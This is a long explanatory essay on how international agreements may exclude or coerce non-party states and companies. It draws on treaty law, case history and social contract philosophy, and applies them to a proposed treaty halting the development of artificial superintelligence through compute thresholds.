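# Excluding and coercing states and companies that stay outside an international agreement

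## What non-parties are and why they matter to an agreement

An international agreement is a set of rules that states accept, usually by signing and ratifying a treaty. A state that has accepted the rules is a party, and is legally obliged to the other parties to follow them. A state that never accepted the rules, or that later left the agreement, is a non-party. Most agreements can work with some non-parties, but non-parties become a problem when they take something valuable that the parties have given up.

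That happened with the fur seals of the North Pacific. In 1893 an arbitration tribunal in Paris restricted hunting at sea by American and British sealers (the British ones were in practice Canadians) in certain seasons and within sixty miles of the Pribilof Islands, the breeding grounds off Alaska. Japan had taken no part in the case, and the rules did not apply to its ships. Japanese crews began hunting the American herd in 1901, and soon 30 to 50 of their vessels were working the Bering Sea every year. *The North Pacific Sealing Convention* (1911), an editorial in the American Journal of International Law, says that this freedom gave them "a very decided advantage" over the Canadians, and that a British promise to stop hunting at sea would plainly be useless without a Japanese one. *The Bering Sea Fur Seal Arbitration* recounts that hunting at sea increased under the tribunal's rules and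 that the herd came close to collapse.

Japan joined with the treaty of 1911, under which the United States, Britain, Japan and Russia all gave up hunting seals at sea. In return, Japan and Britain each got 15 percent of the skins that the Americans and Russians took on land each year, with a $200,000 advance from Washington. Britain, which was already bound by the earlier tribunal's rules, was partly responsible for Japan's staying out until then. In the 1890s Japan had offered to accept those rules if similar ones protected the herds on its own side of the ocean, but Britain refused in deference to the Canadian sealers.

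### Outsiders, cheats and leavers

A non-party is easy to confuse with a party that cheats. The history of nuclear weapons has examples of both, and of a party that withdrew. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, which has 191 parties. North Korea signed it and then left. Iran remained a party but carried out undeclared uranium enrichment. All of these cases come up in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft AI treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit.

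A cheating party has accepted a duty, so the other states can demand an explanation, send inspectors where the treaty provides for them, and call the conduct a breach. A non-party has made no such commitment and has usually let no inspectors in. A state that withdraws also becomes a non-party, but it may keep what it gained as a member. Scher and colleagues worry that a country could join, build up a chip industry with other members' help, and then leave, so their draft makes it harder for parties to sell each other chipmaking machines than chips.

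Not every non-party is a problem. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors to its nuclear facilities. The problem is *refusing actors*: non-parties, or companies or groups based in them, that keep doing what the agreement forbids.

The parties, acting as a coalition, can respond to outsiders with measures of very different severity. *Binding* means placing a legal duty on an actor. *Exclusion* means withholding trade, technology or other benefits from non-parties. *Coercion* means imposing or threatening harm beyond the loss of those benefits, from punitive sanctions up to force. For example, in the first article of the *International Convention—Fur Seals* (1911), the four governments bound only their own citizens, other people subject to their laws, and their vessels. They also closed their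 ports to anyone engaged in hunting seals at sea and banned imports of skins from such hunts. A ship from a fifth country could still hunt without breaking the treaty, but it lost access to four countries' harbors and markets, which is exclusion. Seizing that ship would have been coercion, but the treaty provided for seizure only of the parties' own people and vessels.

### Three ways an outsider can matter

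The mildest is free-riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint without sharing the burden. Suppose the households on a private road pay for a snowplow and one refuses. The others resent that household for using the road for free, but the road still gets cleared. The Japanese sealers were more damaging free-riders, because every seal that a Canadian spared was one more for them to catch.

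An outsider can also draw the regulated industry to its own territory. If one town makes its bars close at eleven and the next town does not, drinkers will go to the next town, and eventually some of the bars will move there too. The first town then loses business and may still be disturbed by the noise.

Deep-sea mining may be going this way now. The International Seabed Authority, set up under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, regulates mining in international waters. It has issued 31 exploration contracts but is still arguing over a code for commercial extraction, and more than 40 governments support a moratorium, according to a campaign group's release, the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). The United States, which never joined the convention, has started its own licensing process, and The Metals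 Company, a Canadian firm, has applied to Washington for a license and a permit to mine in international waters. The company expected an answer by mid-December 2026, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). But by late September the US agency had certified only the exploration application, and conservation groups were suing over that, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). If mining does begin, staying out of it will not protect the parties from the damage, because sediment plumes drift across license boundaries, as Mathlouthi (2026) stresses in *The plume carries no flag*.

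The last possibility is that a single outsider can defeat the agreement's purpose. In a drought, ninety-nine campers may keep an agreement to light no fires, but the forest can still burn down if one other camper lights one. MIRI's researchers place artificial superintelligence in this category. They define it as an AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and they argue that if anyone builds one with present methods, everyone is in danger, wherever the builder is.

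The hardest case is the one where a single outsider is enough to do the harm, because partial success may be worth very little. When outsiders only free-ride, each new member adds something, and a coalition of most countries gets most of the benefit. When industry moves to non-parties, the loss is roughly the size of the industry that moved, and the parties can try to offset it, for instance by refusing to buy the product. When one actor is enough, the coalition has to keep every capable outsider from acting, indefinitely. Suppose, for illustration, that ten outsiders each have an independent 2 percent chance per year of doing the forbidden thing. The chance that none of them does it in ten years is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13 percent. If five of the ten join and keep their word, the chance rises only to about 36 percent.

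The last holdout also has a strong bargaining position, since its signature is worth nearly as much to the others as the whole agreement. And the coalition may not get a second chance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is generally credited with limiting the number of nuclear states, even though four countries acquired nuclear weapons despite it. Scher and colleagues think a comparable record on superintelligence would be a failure, because superintelligence must not be built even once.

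Whether AI belongs in this class is disputed. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the risk of human extinction from AI at around 10 percent, and argue that even a risk that size would justify a worldwide halt. Someone who thinks that superintelligence is far off, or that its builders could control it, will see a non-party as closer to the state that licenses seabed mining. On that view, the non-party gains business and perhaps a military advantage, and its rivals can respond in familiar ways.

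### Training compute and the MIRI draft

To limit AI by treaty, governments need something they can measure, and most proposals use *training compute*. An AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, and training repeatedly adjusts them until the model does well on its training data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A chip's speed, by contrast, is measured in operations per second.

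A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which the law requires a developer to report, accept supervision or stop. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals for such agreements, gives the usual reasons for basing thresholds on compute. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and compute comes from physical chips with a concentrated supply chain, so authorities can count the chips and cut off the supply. Regulators would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can predict that reliably before training. Compute is still a crude measure. Its link to capability is an observed pattern rather than a law of nature, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given capability requires, by a factor of about three a year on the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. A fixed threshold therefore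 allows more capable models over time. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations) for models that pose "systemic risk". Proposals for international agreements have mostly set lower thresholds, some as low as 10^21 FLOP.

The MIRI draft of November 2025 is the most fully worked out of the strict proposals. A coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, while leaving existing AI in use. The two countries would at first be the only members of its Executive Council, which acts by consensus, and a technical body would do the monitoring. The main rules depend on the size of the training run:

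| Training compute | Rule in the MIRI draft | Time needed on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to about a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors, monitoring | A week to two years |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban | More than two years |
| Further training of existing models, above 10^23 FLOP | Ban | More than ten weeks |

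Many existing models are already above the level where the ban starts. Between 50 and 100 had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. These models could stay in use, but a separate, lower limit on further training is meant to stop developers from improving them much.

The last column of the table depends on the draft's other main number, a threshold of 16 *H100-equivalents*. Chips differ in speed, so the draft measures capacity relative to the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that performs about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Under the draft, any cluster above the threshold must be in a declared site that inspectors monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares such a cluster to that of a well-funded university laboratory, so the rule would affect almost no private owners.

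The limit of 16 chips is meant to slow cheating. An H100 works about twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, but a real training run gets perhaps half of the theoretical speed, so the two factors cancel and sixteen chips perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. Someone with a hidden cluster of that size could pass the supervision threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach the ban at 10^24. The drafters call their numbers best guesses and concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

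They also wrote the draft with outsiders in mind. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if the United States and China paused without global enforcement, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. The draft would not require parties to police non-parties themselves, but it would require them to "assist, or not impede" reasonable efforts by others to do so. Those efforts start with denying non-parties AI chips and include force as a last resort.

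Two versions of the draft are in circulation, and "the MIRI draft" here means the November version. The other, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It has the same training thresholds but different institutions. An International Superintelligence Agency answers to a conference of all the parties, and a council of 15, with five seats reserved for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, decides most matters by majority vote. A small state that joined would have a vote under the website version, but under the November version it would be accepting rules that Washington and Beijing control.

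Scholefield and colleagues propose a milder, conditional AI safety treaty. Developers could train models above a compute threshold as long as they passed audits, and national AI safety institutes could have the work paused if they found the risk unacceptable. A refusing actor would then be escaping audits, whereas under the MIRI draft it would be building systems that nobody else was allowed to build.

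### Four views of what a coalition may do

On the consent view, a treaty creates duties only for states that accept it, so a coalition may persuade and bargain with outsiders but cannot make law for them. On the social contract view, people who share a danger may sometimes be compelled to obey the rules that protect everyone, whether or not they agreed to them. On the exclusion view, members should keep trade and technology for those who join, so that joining is worth more than refusing, regardless of whether outsiders have a duty to comply. On the prevention view, others may use force to stop a refusing actor that could do irreparable harm on its own.

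## The consent view: a treaty binds only those who accept it

The consent view comes close to describing existing law. Its central rule goes back to Roman contract law, under which an agreement could neither harm nor benefit a third party, meaning anyone who had not made it. Lawyers still quote the rule in Latin, as *pacta tertiis nec nocent nec prosunt*. If two neighbors agree to play no music after ten, the family across the street is not bound by their agreement. Treaty lawyers call a state that is not a party to a treaty a "third state".

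The rule rests on state sovereignty as well as on contract law. The commentary to the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) bases it on "the sovereignty and independence of States". The Commission is a UN body of legal experts, and governments negotiated the modern law of treaties from its text. A national parliament can bind citizens who voted against a law, but states have no parliament above them, and each is legally the equal of the others. If ten states could bind an eleventh by signing a treaty, they would be acting as its legislature without giving it a vote. The German lawyer Schweisfurth (1985), in *International Treaties and Third States*, argues that such a power would openly contradict the equality and independence of states.

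Small states have had practical reasons to insist on consent. In 1964 the Commission debated whether some treaties might bind the whole world. According to the United Nations' record, one member feared that governments would read such a rule as approval of world government by the great powers, which had used such treaties to impose terms on small countries. Rozakis (1975) recounts in *Treaties and Third States* that newly independent and socialist states then pressed for a strict consent rule at the Vienna conference of 1968–69. Western lawyers were more willing to accept that a rule could bind a state without its individual agreement, but no government at the conference contested the general principle of consent.

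The principle also covers weapons. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held that international law limits a state's armaments only through rules that the state has accepted, by treaty or otherwise. A state that refused to join a cap on training compute could make the same argument.

### Articles 34 to 38 of the Vienna Convention

Under Article 34 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which has 119 parties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state that is not a party to it, unless that state consents. Courts had long applied the same rule. For example, an article of the Treaty of Versailles declared the old customs-free zones on the French side of the border near Geneva out of date. Switzerland, which was not a party to the treaty, told France that it could accept the article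 but not the abolition of the zones. When France later argued that the article had abolished them, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that the article bound Switzerland only as far as Switzerland had accepted it.

Under Article 35, a treaty provision places a duty on an outsider only if the parties intend it to create that duty and the outsider expressly accepts the duty in writing. The Commission's draft had required only express acceptance, and the final text added the requirement that it be in writing. An outsider therefore doesn't take on a duty by staying silent or by habitually going along with the parties. The *Draft Articles* describe the result as a second agreement, alongside the treaty, between the parties and the outsider. For instance, a state could stay out of a compute treaty but agree in writing to report its large chip clusters, and it would then owe the parties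 only those reports.

Rights are easier to create for a third state than duties, because a state can always decline to use a right. Under Article 36 the parties may grant a right to a third state, a group of states or all states, and a state granted a right is presumed to assent until it indicates otherwise. The Commission's members disagreed about whether such a right exists before the third state accepts it, but they all agreed that a treaty can never impose duties on a non-party by its own force.

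Under Article 37, once an outsider has accepted a duty, changing that duty requires the consent of both the outsider and the parties, unless they agreed otherwise. The parties may withdraw a right they granted to an outsider, unless they meant it to be irrevocable. Article 38 leaves open the possibility that a treaty rule will come to bind outsiders as customary law.

A coalition cannot meet the consent requirement by forcing a state to sign, because Article 52 makes a treaty void if it was obtained by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. The article does not cover economic pressure. Developing countries proposed adding it at the Vienna conference, but Western governments resisted, and the conference settled for a separate declaration condemning such pressure. A state that joins a compute treaty only to regain access to chips has therefore given valid consent.

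### Treaty rules that become custom

Customary international law consists of practices that states generally follow because they believe the law requires them to. A treaty can start such a practice. The rules in the Hague Conventions on land warfare, for example, came to bind states that had never joined the conventions. The Commission did not regard this as an exception to the consent rule, because the duty comes from the custom and not from the treaty. But an outsider can still end up with the same duty, so how much the consent rule protects it depends on how easily a custom forms and whether a state can escape it.

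In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases (1969), Denmark and the Netherlands argued that a treaty method for dividing the seabed bound West Germany, which had signed the treaty but never ratified it. The International Court of Justice disagreed. It said a treaty rule could become custom, but this required extensive and virtually uniform practice, including by the states whose interests the rule specially affected. For a rule about training compute, the specially affected states would presumably be the few able to train the largest models. If several of them kept training, the practice of 150 states without the necessary chips would be weak evidence of custom. Similarly, in 1996 the Court found that continued reliance on nuclear deterrence hindered the emergence of a customary ban on using nuclear weapons.

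The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018) reject "instant custom", the idea that UN votes can replace state practice. A resolution can be evidence of a customary rule but cannot create one by itself.

A state can also exempt itself from a new custom by becoming a *persistent objector*. It must object clearly while the rule is still forming and make its objection known to other states. The custom then does not apply to it for as long as it maintains the objection. Some states did this when the limit of the territorial sea was moving out to twelve miles. The conditions are strict, but a refusing actor's government would probably meet them without trying, because it would have been objecting publicly since the treaty negotiations.

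The consent view is harder to defend for states that never had the chance to object. In a May 1966 debate, printed with the International Law Commission's *855th Meeting* (1966), one member stressed that a newly independent state is bound by existing customs that it had no part in making. Schweisfurth prefers a stricter reading of Article 38, under which a custom binds only states that have themselves recognized it. Otherwise, he argues, a majority could impose a treaty on outsiders simply by calling it custom. His reading protects consent completely, but it is hard to reconcile with the *North Sea* judgment or with the persistent objector rule, which would be unnecessary if states that stayed silent were not bound.

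The clearest exception to consent is *peremptory norms*, rules such as the bans on genocide, slavery and aggression. States cannot contract out of them, and the Commission concluded in 2022 that a state cannot exempt itself by persistently objecting either. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, a norm has this status only if the international community of states as a whole accepts that no departure from it is permitted, so acceptance by a coalition would fall well short.

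### Treaties said to bind everyone

Some lawyers claim that certain treaties create *objective regimes*, which bind all states, including those that never accepted them. The usual examples are treaties that demilitarize a territory or open a canal or river to all ships. In 1856 Britain, France and Russia agreed that Russia would not fortify the Åland Islands in the Baltic. After Finland became independent with the islands as part of its territory, a committee of jurists advised the League of Nations in 1920 that Finland had to respect the arrangement and that Sweden could rely on it, although neither had signed the treaty.

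The Commission considered a special article on objective regimes but left it out because it doubted that states would accept it. Salerno (2011), in *Treaties Establishing Objective Regimes*, argues that the Vienna Convention neglected the matter, and that these treaties can affect third states even when they do not express customary law. Schweisfurth replies that nothing in the record requires a special category. Only the Åland Islands and Namibia offer real precedents, and in the Åland case Finland had arguably only inherited Russia's obligation with the territory. In the other cases, outsiders had tacitly accepted the regime or a custom had developed.

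He has the better argument when it comes to a compute treaty. The classic regimes each govern one place, and the state that owns the place has usually agreed, as Egypt has to the rules for the Suez Canal. A compute treaty that claimed to bind everyone would regulate what outsiders do on their own territory. Even the Antarctic Treaty, which supporters of objective regimes cite, addresses its main clause about outsiders to its own parties, who promise to make appropriate efforts, consistent with the UN Charter, so that "no one" acts against the treaty's purposes in Antarctica.

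Several Soviet writers went further and argued that the Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty bound non-parties, because peace depended on these treaties and outsiders could defeat their purpose. Schweisfurth accepts both premises as matters of policy, but answers that the wish to stop outsiders from frustrating a treaty cannot explain why it would bind them. A coalition against superintelligence would be most tempted to make the Soviet argument, which has already failed for treaties on nuclear weapons.

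The Vienna Convention's one express reservation, Article 75, preserves duties that an aggressor state incurs through measures taken in conformity with the UN Charter. The drafters had in mind the Allies' agreements about defeated Germany. Schweisfurth tests this example by supposing that the Soviet Union had occupied all of Germany alone and issued the same terms as a declaration. The terms would have had the same force without a treaty, so their basis must have been Germany's responsibility for the war and the law of occupation. In any case, Article 75 does not cover a state that merely declines to join a treaty, because that state is not an aggressor.

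### The Security Council as a legislator

Under Article 2(6) of the UN Charter, the organization "shall ensure" that non-members act in accordance with its principles as far as peace and security require. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen read this in 1950 as a revolutionary attempt to bind states that had not signed. The more cautious reading, which Schweisfurth shares, is that the clause places a duty only on the UN. Switzerland, then outside the UN, took that position when the Security Council ordered sanctions on Rhodesia in the 1960s. It denied that the sanctions bound it but voluntarily took steps to keep traders from using Switzerland to evade them. The dispute matters much less now that the UN has 193 members.

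For those members the Council has a much stronger power. Under Article 25 of the Charter they agree to carry out its decisions, and under Article 103 their Charter duties override their duties under other treaties. For decades the Council used this power in particular cases, such as a war or a regime it wanted to isolate. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it began to issue general rules. Resolution 1373 required every state to make financing terrorism a crime. Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously in April 2004, requires every state to outlaw the making, acquisition or use of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons by non-state actors, and to keep effective controls over exports, borders and sensitive materials.

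Resolution 1540 imposed binding non-proliferation duties on India, Israel and Pakistan, all outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, without requiring them to join any agreement. It did not restrict their own arsenals. A similar resolution could order every government to stop private companies on its territory from training AI models above a compute threshold, whether or not it had joined a compute treaty.

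Defenders of the consent view can say that this is still consent, given in advance when a state joined the UN. This is formally correct, but it stretches the idea of consent. India objected in 2004 that lawmaking by the Security Council would upset the balance between it and the General Assembly, where every member has a vote. A government that agreed in 1945 or 1960 to obey a body that handles emergencies may not have thought it was also agreeing to let fifteen states write its criminal code. A binding resolution also does not guarantee compliance. Many states have still not passed all the laws that Resolution 1540 requires.

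The vote is the more serious limit. The Council must first find a threat to the peace, and a binding decision then needs nine of its fifteen members, with none of the five permanent members against. A coalition led by the United States and China would hold two of the five vetoes, but would still need Britain, France and Russia to support the resolution or abstain. Each permanent member can therefore block any obligation it does not want to accept, and can also use its veto to protect a friendly state.

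### Reaching outsiders through the parties' own territory

A state may regulate what anyone does on its territory, including foreigners. Parties to a treaty can use this power to affect outsiders without placing any duty on an outside government. For example, parties to MARPOL, the main convention on pollution from ships, apply its standards to all foreign ships in their ports, so that ships from non-parties get no more favorable treatment than ships from parties. A non-party remains free to register ships that don't meet the standards, but those ships will have trouble finding ports where they can unload.

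The International Criminal Court is the most disputed case. It tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and, under narrower conditions, aggression. Under Article 12 of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute of 1998, it can generally act if the accused is a national of a party or if the crime took place on a party's territory. An American accused of torturing prisoners in Afghanistan, which joined in 2003, can therefore be tried there even though the United States never joined. In 2020 the court's appeals judges authorized an investigation that covered such allegations.

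Since the negotiations in Rome, the United States has objected to the International Criminal Court trying citizens of states that have not joined it. It argues that soldiers and officials carry out government policy, so trying them means judging the policy of a state that never accepted the court, and a treaty cannot authorize that. The court's defenders answer that the Rome Statute imposes no duty on the United States. Afghanistan could always try foreigners for crimes committed on its territory, without their governments' permission, and it has given some of that power to the court.

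The defenders are right that the Rome Statute does not break Article 34. The American argument is stronger on the narrower question of whether a state can hand over its power to try foreigners when the case is really about another government's official acts. The United States has not applied its objection consistently. It sanctioned the court's prosecutor in 2020 over the Afghan investigation, and imposed new sanctions in 2025 after the court issued warrants for leaders of Israel, another non-party. But when the court issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin in 2023 over crimes in Ukraine, President Biden called it justified, although Russia is not a party either.

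Parties to a compute treaty could do a good deal with their power over their own territory. They could prosecute foreign engineers who rented data centers there for a forbidden training run, and punish local firms that supplied such a run abroad. That power would not reach a company in a non-party state that used only that state's chips, staff and electricity.

### What a coalition may do to a state that has broken no duty

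The consent rule protects an outsider's rights but not its interests. Schweisfurth gives the example of the North Atlantic Treaty, which hurt the Soviet Union's security interests. The Soviet Union could complain, and in 1951 it tried to discourage Turkey from joining, but it had no legal means of opposing the alliance.

Economic agreements can hurt outsiders in the same way. Under the International Coffee Agreement of 1983, members had to limit their coffee imports from non-members whenever export quotas were in effect. A coffee-growing country outside the agreement lost sales, but it could still grow and export as much as it liked to anyone who would buy. Schweisfurth therefore finds no breach of the third-state rule. The ozone treaty's ban on trade with non-parties has the same legal structure.

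In international law, a *retorsion* is an unfriendly but lawful act by a state. Ending voluntary aid, recalling an ambassador and refusing to sell chips are all retorsions, provided the state has not promised otherwise. A coalition can therefore use retorsions even against a target that has not broken the law.

A *countermeasure* is an act that would normally be illegal but is allowed in response to another state's breach of a duty. For example, if a treaty gives an outsider's airlines the right to land at a coalition member's airports, the member may suspend that right only if the outsider has first broken a duty it owed to the member. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility set the conditions. The injured state must aim to bring the wrongdoer back into compliance, must generally call on it to comply and offer to negotiate, and must keep its response proportionate.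 It may not use force or violate fundamental human rights. A state that never joined a compute treaty commits no wrong against the coalition just by training a large model, so the coalition may not use countermeasures against it on that ground.

The *Nicaragua* judgment is the main authority on how hard a coalition may press a state with lawful acts alone. Besides arming rebels and mining harbors, the United States had cut off aid to Nicaragua, reduced its sugar quota by 90 percent and, in 1985, imposed a full trade embargo. The International Court condemned the military measures but found that the economic ones did not violate the customary ban on intervening in another state's affairs. It also found that a state need not continue trading with another longer than it sees fit, unless it has a specific duty to do so. The United States did have such a duty, and the Court held that the embargo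 violated a treaty of friendship and commerce that the two countries had signed in 1956.

The judgment gives a coalition wide freedom, though the Court explained this part very briefly. Developing countries have long cited a 1970 General Assembly declaration that no state may use economic measures to coerce another into giving up its sovereign rights. A complete embargo by most of the world's economy, meant to make a state abandon a lawful technology, would be a much harder test of the judgment than a sugar quota was.

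Today the specific duty is most likely to come from the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members may not restrict trade with one another unless an exception applies. A dispute over shrimp shows how far the exceptions go. Sea turtles drown in shrimp nets, and an American law of 1989 banned shrimp from countries that did not protect turtles about as well as the United States did. In practice, exporting countries had to require trapdoors in the nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand had not agreed to use the trapdoors, and they complained.

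The WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 1998 that a country could in principle make access to its market depend on such a policy, under the exception for conserving exhaustible natural resources. But it found that the United States had applied its law unfairly. The United States demanded essentially its own program whatever the local conditions, and turned away shrimp caught with trapdoors if the exporting country lacked certification. It had also negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but had not seriously tried to negotiate one with the four countries that complained. After the ruling, the United States made its rules more flexible and opened talks with countries around the Indian Ocean. Malaysia sued again and lost in 2001, when the Appellate Body held that the United States had to negotiate in good faith but did not have to wait until the talks succeeded.

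A coalition can lawfully exclude WTO members that stay outside its agreement if it has a recognized reason, treats similar countries alike, accepts equivalent safeguards and first makes a real offer to negotiate. Countries that ban AI chip exports would more likely invoke the national security exception. A WTO panel ruled in 2019 that governments do not have the final say on whether that exception applies, but it gave them broad discretion.

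### When a lawful outsider endangers everyone

The consent view is weakest when exclusion neither stops the outsider nor matters to it. Suppose a state outside a compute treaty has enough chips of its own and starts a training run that the parties believe could kill everyone. The state has not breached the treaty, so the parties cannot use a breach to justify countermeasures. The Security Council may be deadlocked, and the law on self-defence fits poorly because no one has been attacked. The parties can only keep bargaining and refusing to trade while the run continues.

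Supporters of this view reply that a state outside the treaty is still bound by the rest of international law. Under customary law, every state must take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not cause significant harm to other states' environment. In its climate opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice applied this duty to states outside the climate treaties. It added that a non-party that does not cooperate with the parties in an equivalent way bears the full burden of showing that its policies meet its customary duties. If a court extended this reasoning to AI, the government of a reckless developer would be breaking international law, and other states could take countermeasures against it. That would be a considerable extension, from emissions whose effects scientists have measured to a danger that many experts still dispute, and the court would have to make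 it before the training run finished.

Defenders of the consent view also reply that if one coalition may bind outsiders whenever it judges the danger great enough, then every coalition may, including one that is mistaken or wants to keep a profitable technology for itself. Under the November version of the MIRI draft, the United States and China would make that judgment for everyone else. Someone who thinks the danger is remote will find this reply convincing. It is much less convincing to someone who expects a single training run to end in extinction, because under the consent view people would have to accept being killed by an outsider that had never agreed to forgo that run.

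## The social contract view: when those who stay out may be compelled

Social contract theories ask what people without a government, in what philosophers call the *state of nature*, would agree to in order to escape it. The agreement explains why those who made it must obey. Someone who refused to join is a harder case, because he has promised the others nothing but lives beside them and may threaten their safety or profit from it. The main social contract theorists disagree about what he and the group owe each other, and about when the group may use force on him. They also applied the idea to governments, because rulers with no authority above them are in a state of nature with one another.

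### Hobbes and Locke on those who stay out

In Thomas Hobbes' *Leviathan* (1651), people escape the state of nature by agreeing with one another to hand their power to a ruler or assembly that the majority picks. Anyone who took part in the meeting has tacitly agreed to accept the result, even if he voted against it. Hobbes argues that someone who never took part, and whom nobody asked, must also submit or "be left in the condition of warre he was in before", where anyone may destroy him without injustice.

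Hobbes thinks that justice depends on government. He writes that where there is no common power there is no law, and where there is no law there is no injustice. An outsider therefore does no wrong by refusing to join the group, and neither side wrongs the other by attacking. This leaves both sides free to fight, but it does not give the group a right to be obeyed. A coalition that relied on Hobbes could not call it unjust if the outsider attacked first.

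Locke, in *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), believes that people have rights before there is any government, and his position is much closer to the consent view. He argues that nobody comes under another's political power without his own consent. Any number of people may form a community, because this takes nothing from the rest, who keep the liberty they had. The majority can then bind the members, since a community that needed unanimity for every decision would fall apart at once, but it cannot bind anyone else. Locke writes that the lawmakers of England, France or Holland have no authority over a Native American.

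Locke limits the outsider's liberty in two ways. Someone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or travels on its roads tacitly accepts its laws while he does so. And everyone is subject to the law of nature, which forbids harming other people's lives, health, liberty or possessions. In the state of nature, anyone may punish an offender as far as restraint and reparation require. Locke uses this right to explain why a state may punish a foreigner who commits a crime on its territory. The foreigner never helped to make the state's laws, so the magistrate must be using a right that every person has.

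In Locke's view, a group may use force on an outsider because of what he does to others, but never for staying out. Locke mostly has in mind people who have attacked someone or plainly intend to. He gives much less guidance about people who endanger others without meaning to, such as a neighbor who keeps barrels of gunpowder in his shed.

### Kant: compelling neighbors but not states

Immanuel Kant thought that an outsider could wrong his neighbors without harming them. People live on a finite surface, and *The Moral Foundation of Right*, a study of Kant's legal philosophy, says they cannot avoid interacting. In sections 42 to 44 of his *Doctrine of Right* (1797), Kant argues that people who have to live side by side must leave the state of nature and accept public laws and courts.

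The argument does not assume that people are wicked. Suppose two honest farmers disagree about the boundary between their fields. Each does what seems right to him, and no judge has the authority to settle the dispute, so if one gives way he is only submitting to the other's opinion. Neither can be sure that the other will keep to any boundary, and Kant holds that nobody has to respect another's possessions without assurance that the other will respect his. Ripstein (2009), in *Force and Freedom*, finds three defects here: one person's claim to property cannot by itself bind others, nobody has assurance, and general principles do not settle particular disputes.

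A farmer who refuses to accept a common court therefore keeps his neighbor dependent on the farmer's private judgment. Kant regards that refusal as a wrong in itself and lets the neighbor compel him to enter a common legal order. The same work, which an older translation calls the *Science of Right*, justifies this force on the ground that resisting a hindrance to freedom promotes freedom. In return, the group owes the farmer the same laws and courts as everyone else and may not make him a servant. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant also lets him move away instead.

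The Lockean philosopher A. John Simmons complains that Kant never clearly explains why people must leave the state of nature when they could respect each other's rights within it. Varden (2009), in *Nozick's Reply to the Anarchist*, quotes and rejects this complaint. It is persuasive when the rights are obvious, such as the right not to be stabbed, but weaker when honest people disagree about what their rights are, because they then cannot agree on how to respect them.

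Kant thought that states, like individuals, ought to leave their lawless condition, but he did not think others could compel them to. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* he argued that others no longer have this right once a state has a lawful constitution of its own. He proposed a voluntary league that members could leave. If a state were forced into a larger one, its citizens might lose the courts and laws they already have, whereas people in the state of nature have none to lose.

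This reason protects a state from foreign rule. It gives less protection to a state that others want to stop from doing one dangerous thing, since its courts and laws would remain in place. Kant also allowed states to use force against each other in response to threats. In section 56 of the *Doctrine of Right*, he counts another state's preparations for war as such a threat, and even an alarming growth in its power. That would cover almost any rising country, but Kant was describing what lawlessness permits, which he saw as a reason to end lawlessness. In section 60, he describes an "unjust enemy", a state whose declared principles would make peace impossible if every state acted on them. Other states may unite against it, but they may not divide up its territory.

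### Nozick's argument about independents

The American libertarian Robert Nozick took up the problem of the dangerous neighbor, which Locke had neglected. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) he tried to answer anarchists such as Murray Rothbard, who held that a state cannot monopolize force without violating the rights of people who never agreed to it. He and Rothbard had argued about this at length in the late 1960s, as Eric Mack recounts in an essay for the book's fiftieth anniversary.

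Nozick imagines a state of nature in which people hire private agencies to protect them, until one agency dominates the area. A few *independents* stay out and enforce their own rights. Suppose an independent's cow disappears, he concludes from tea leaves that one of the agency's clients stole it, and he sets out to punish the client. Nozick's argument runs as follows:

1. The agency has only the rights that its clients had as individuals and passed on to it. Its size gives it no new ones.
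2. Punishing people violates their rights unless they are guilty. Someone who knows this may not punish until he has established guilt from the best position he can feasibly reach. The man with the tea leaves has not done so, even if he happens to be right.
3. Anyone may therefore resist an unreliable or unfair procedure and punish those who use it on him. A client can ask the agency to do this for him.
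4. Everyone has this right, but only the strongest agency can exercise it against all others. In practice it decides which procedures anyone may use on its clients, although it claims no special right to do so.
5. The ban leaves independents unable to defend themselves against the clients, and some of them might never have punished an innocent person. The clients have bought safety at the independents' expense and must compensate them. The cheapest way is usually to protect the independents against the clients, for a reduced fee if they cannot afford the full one.

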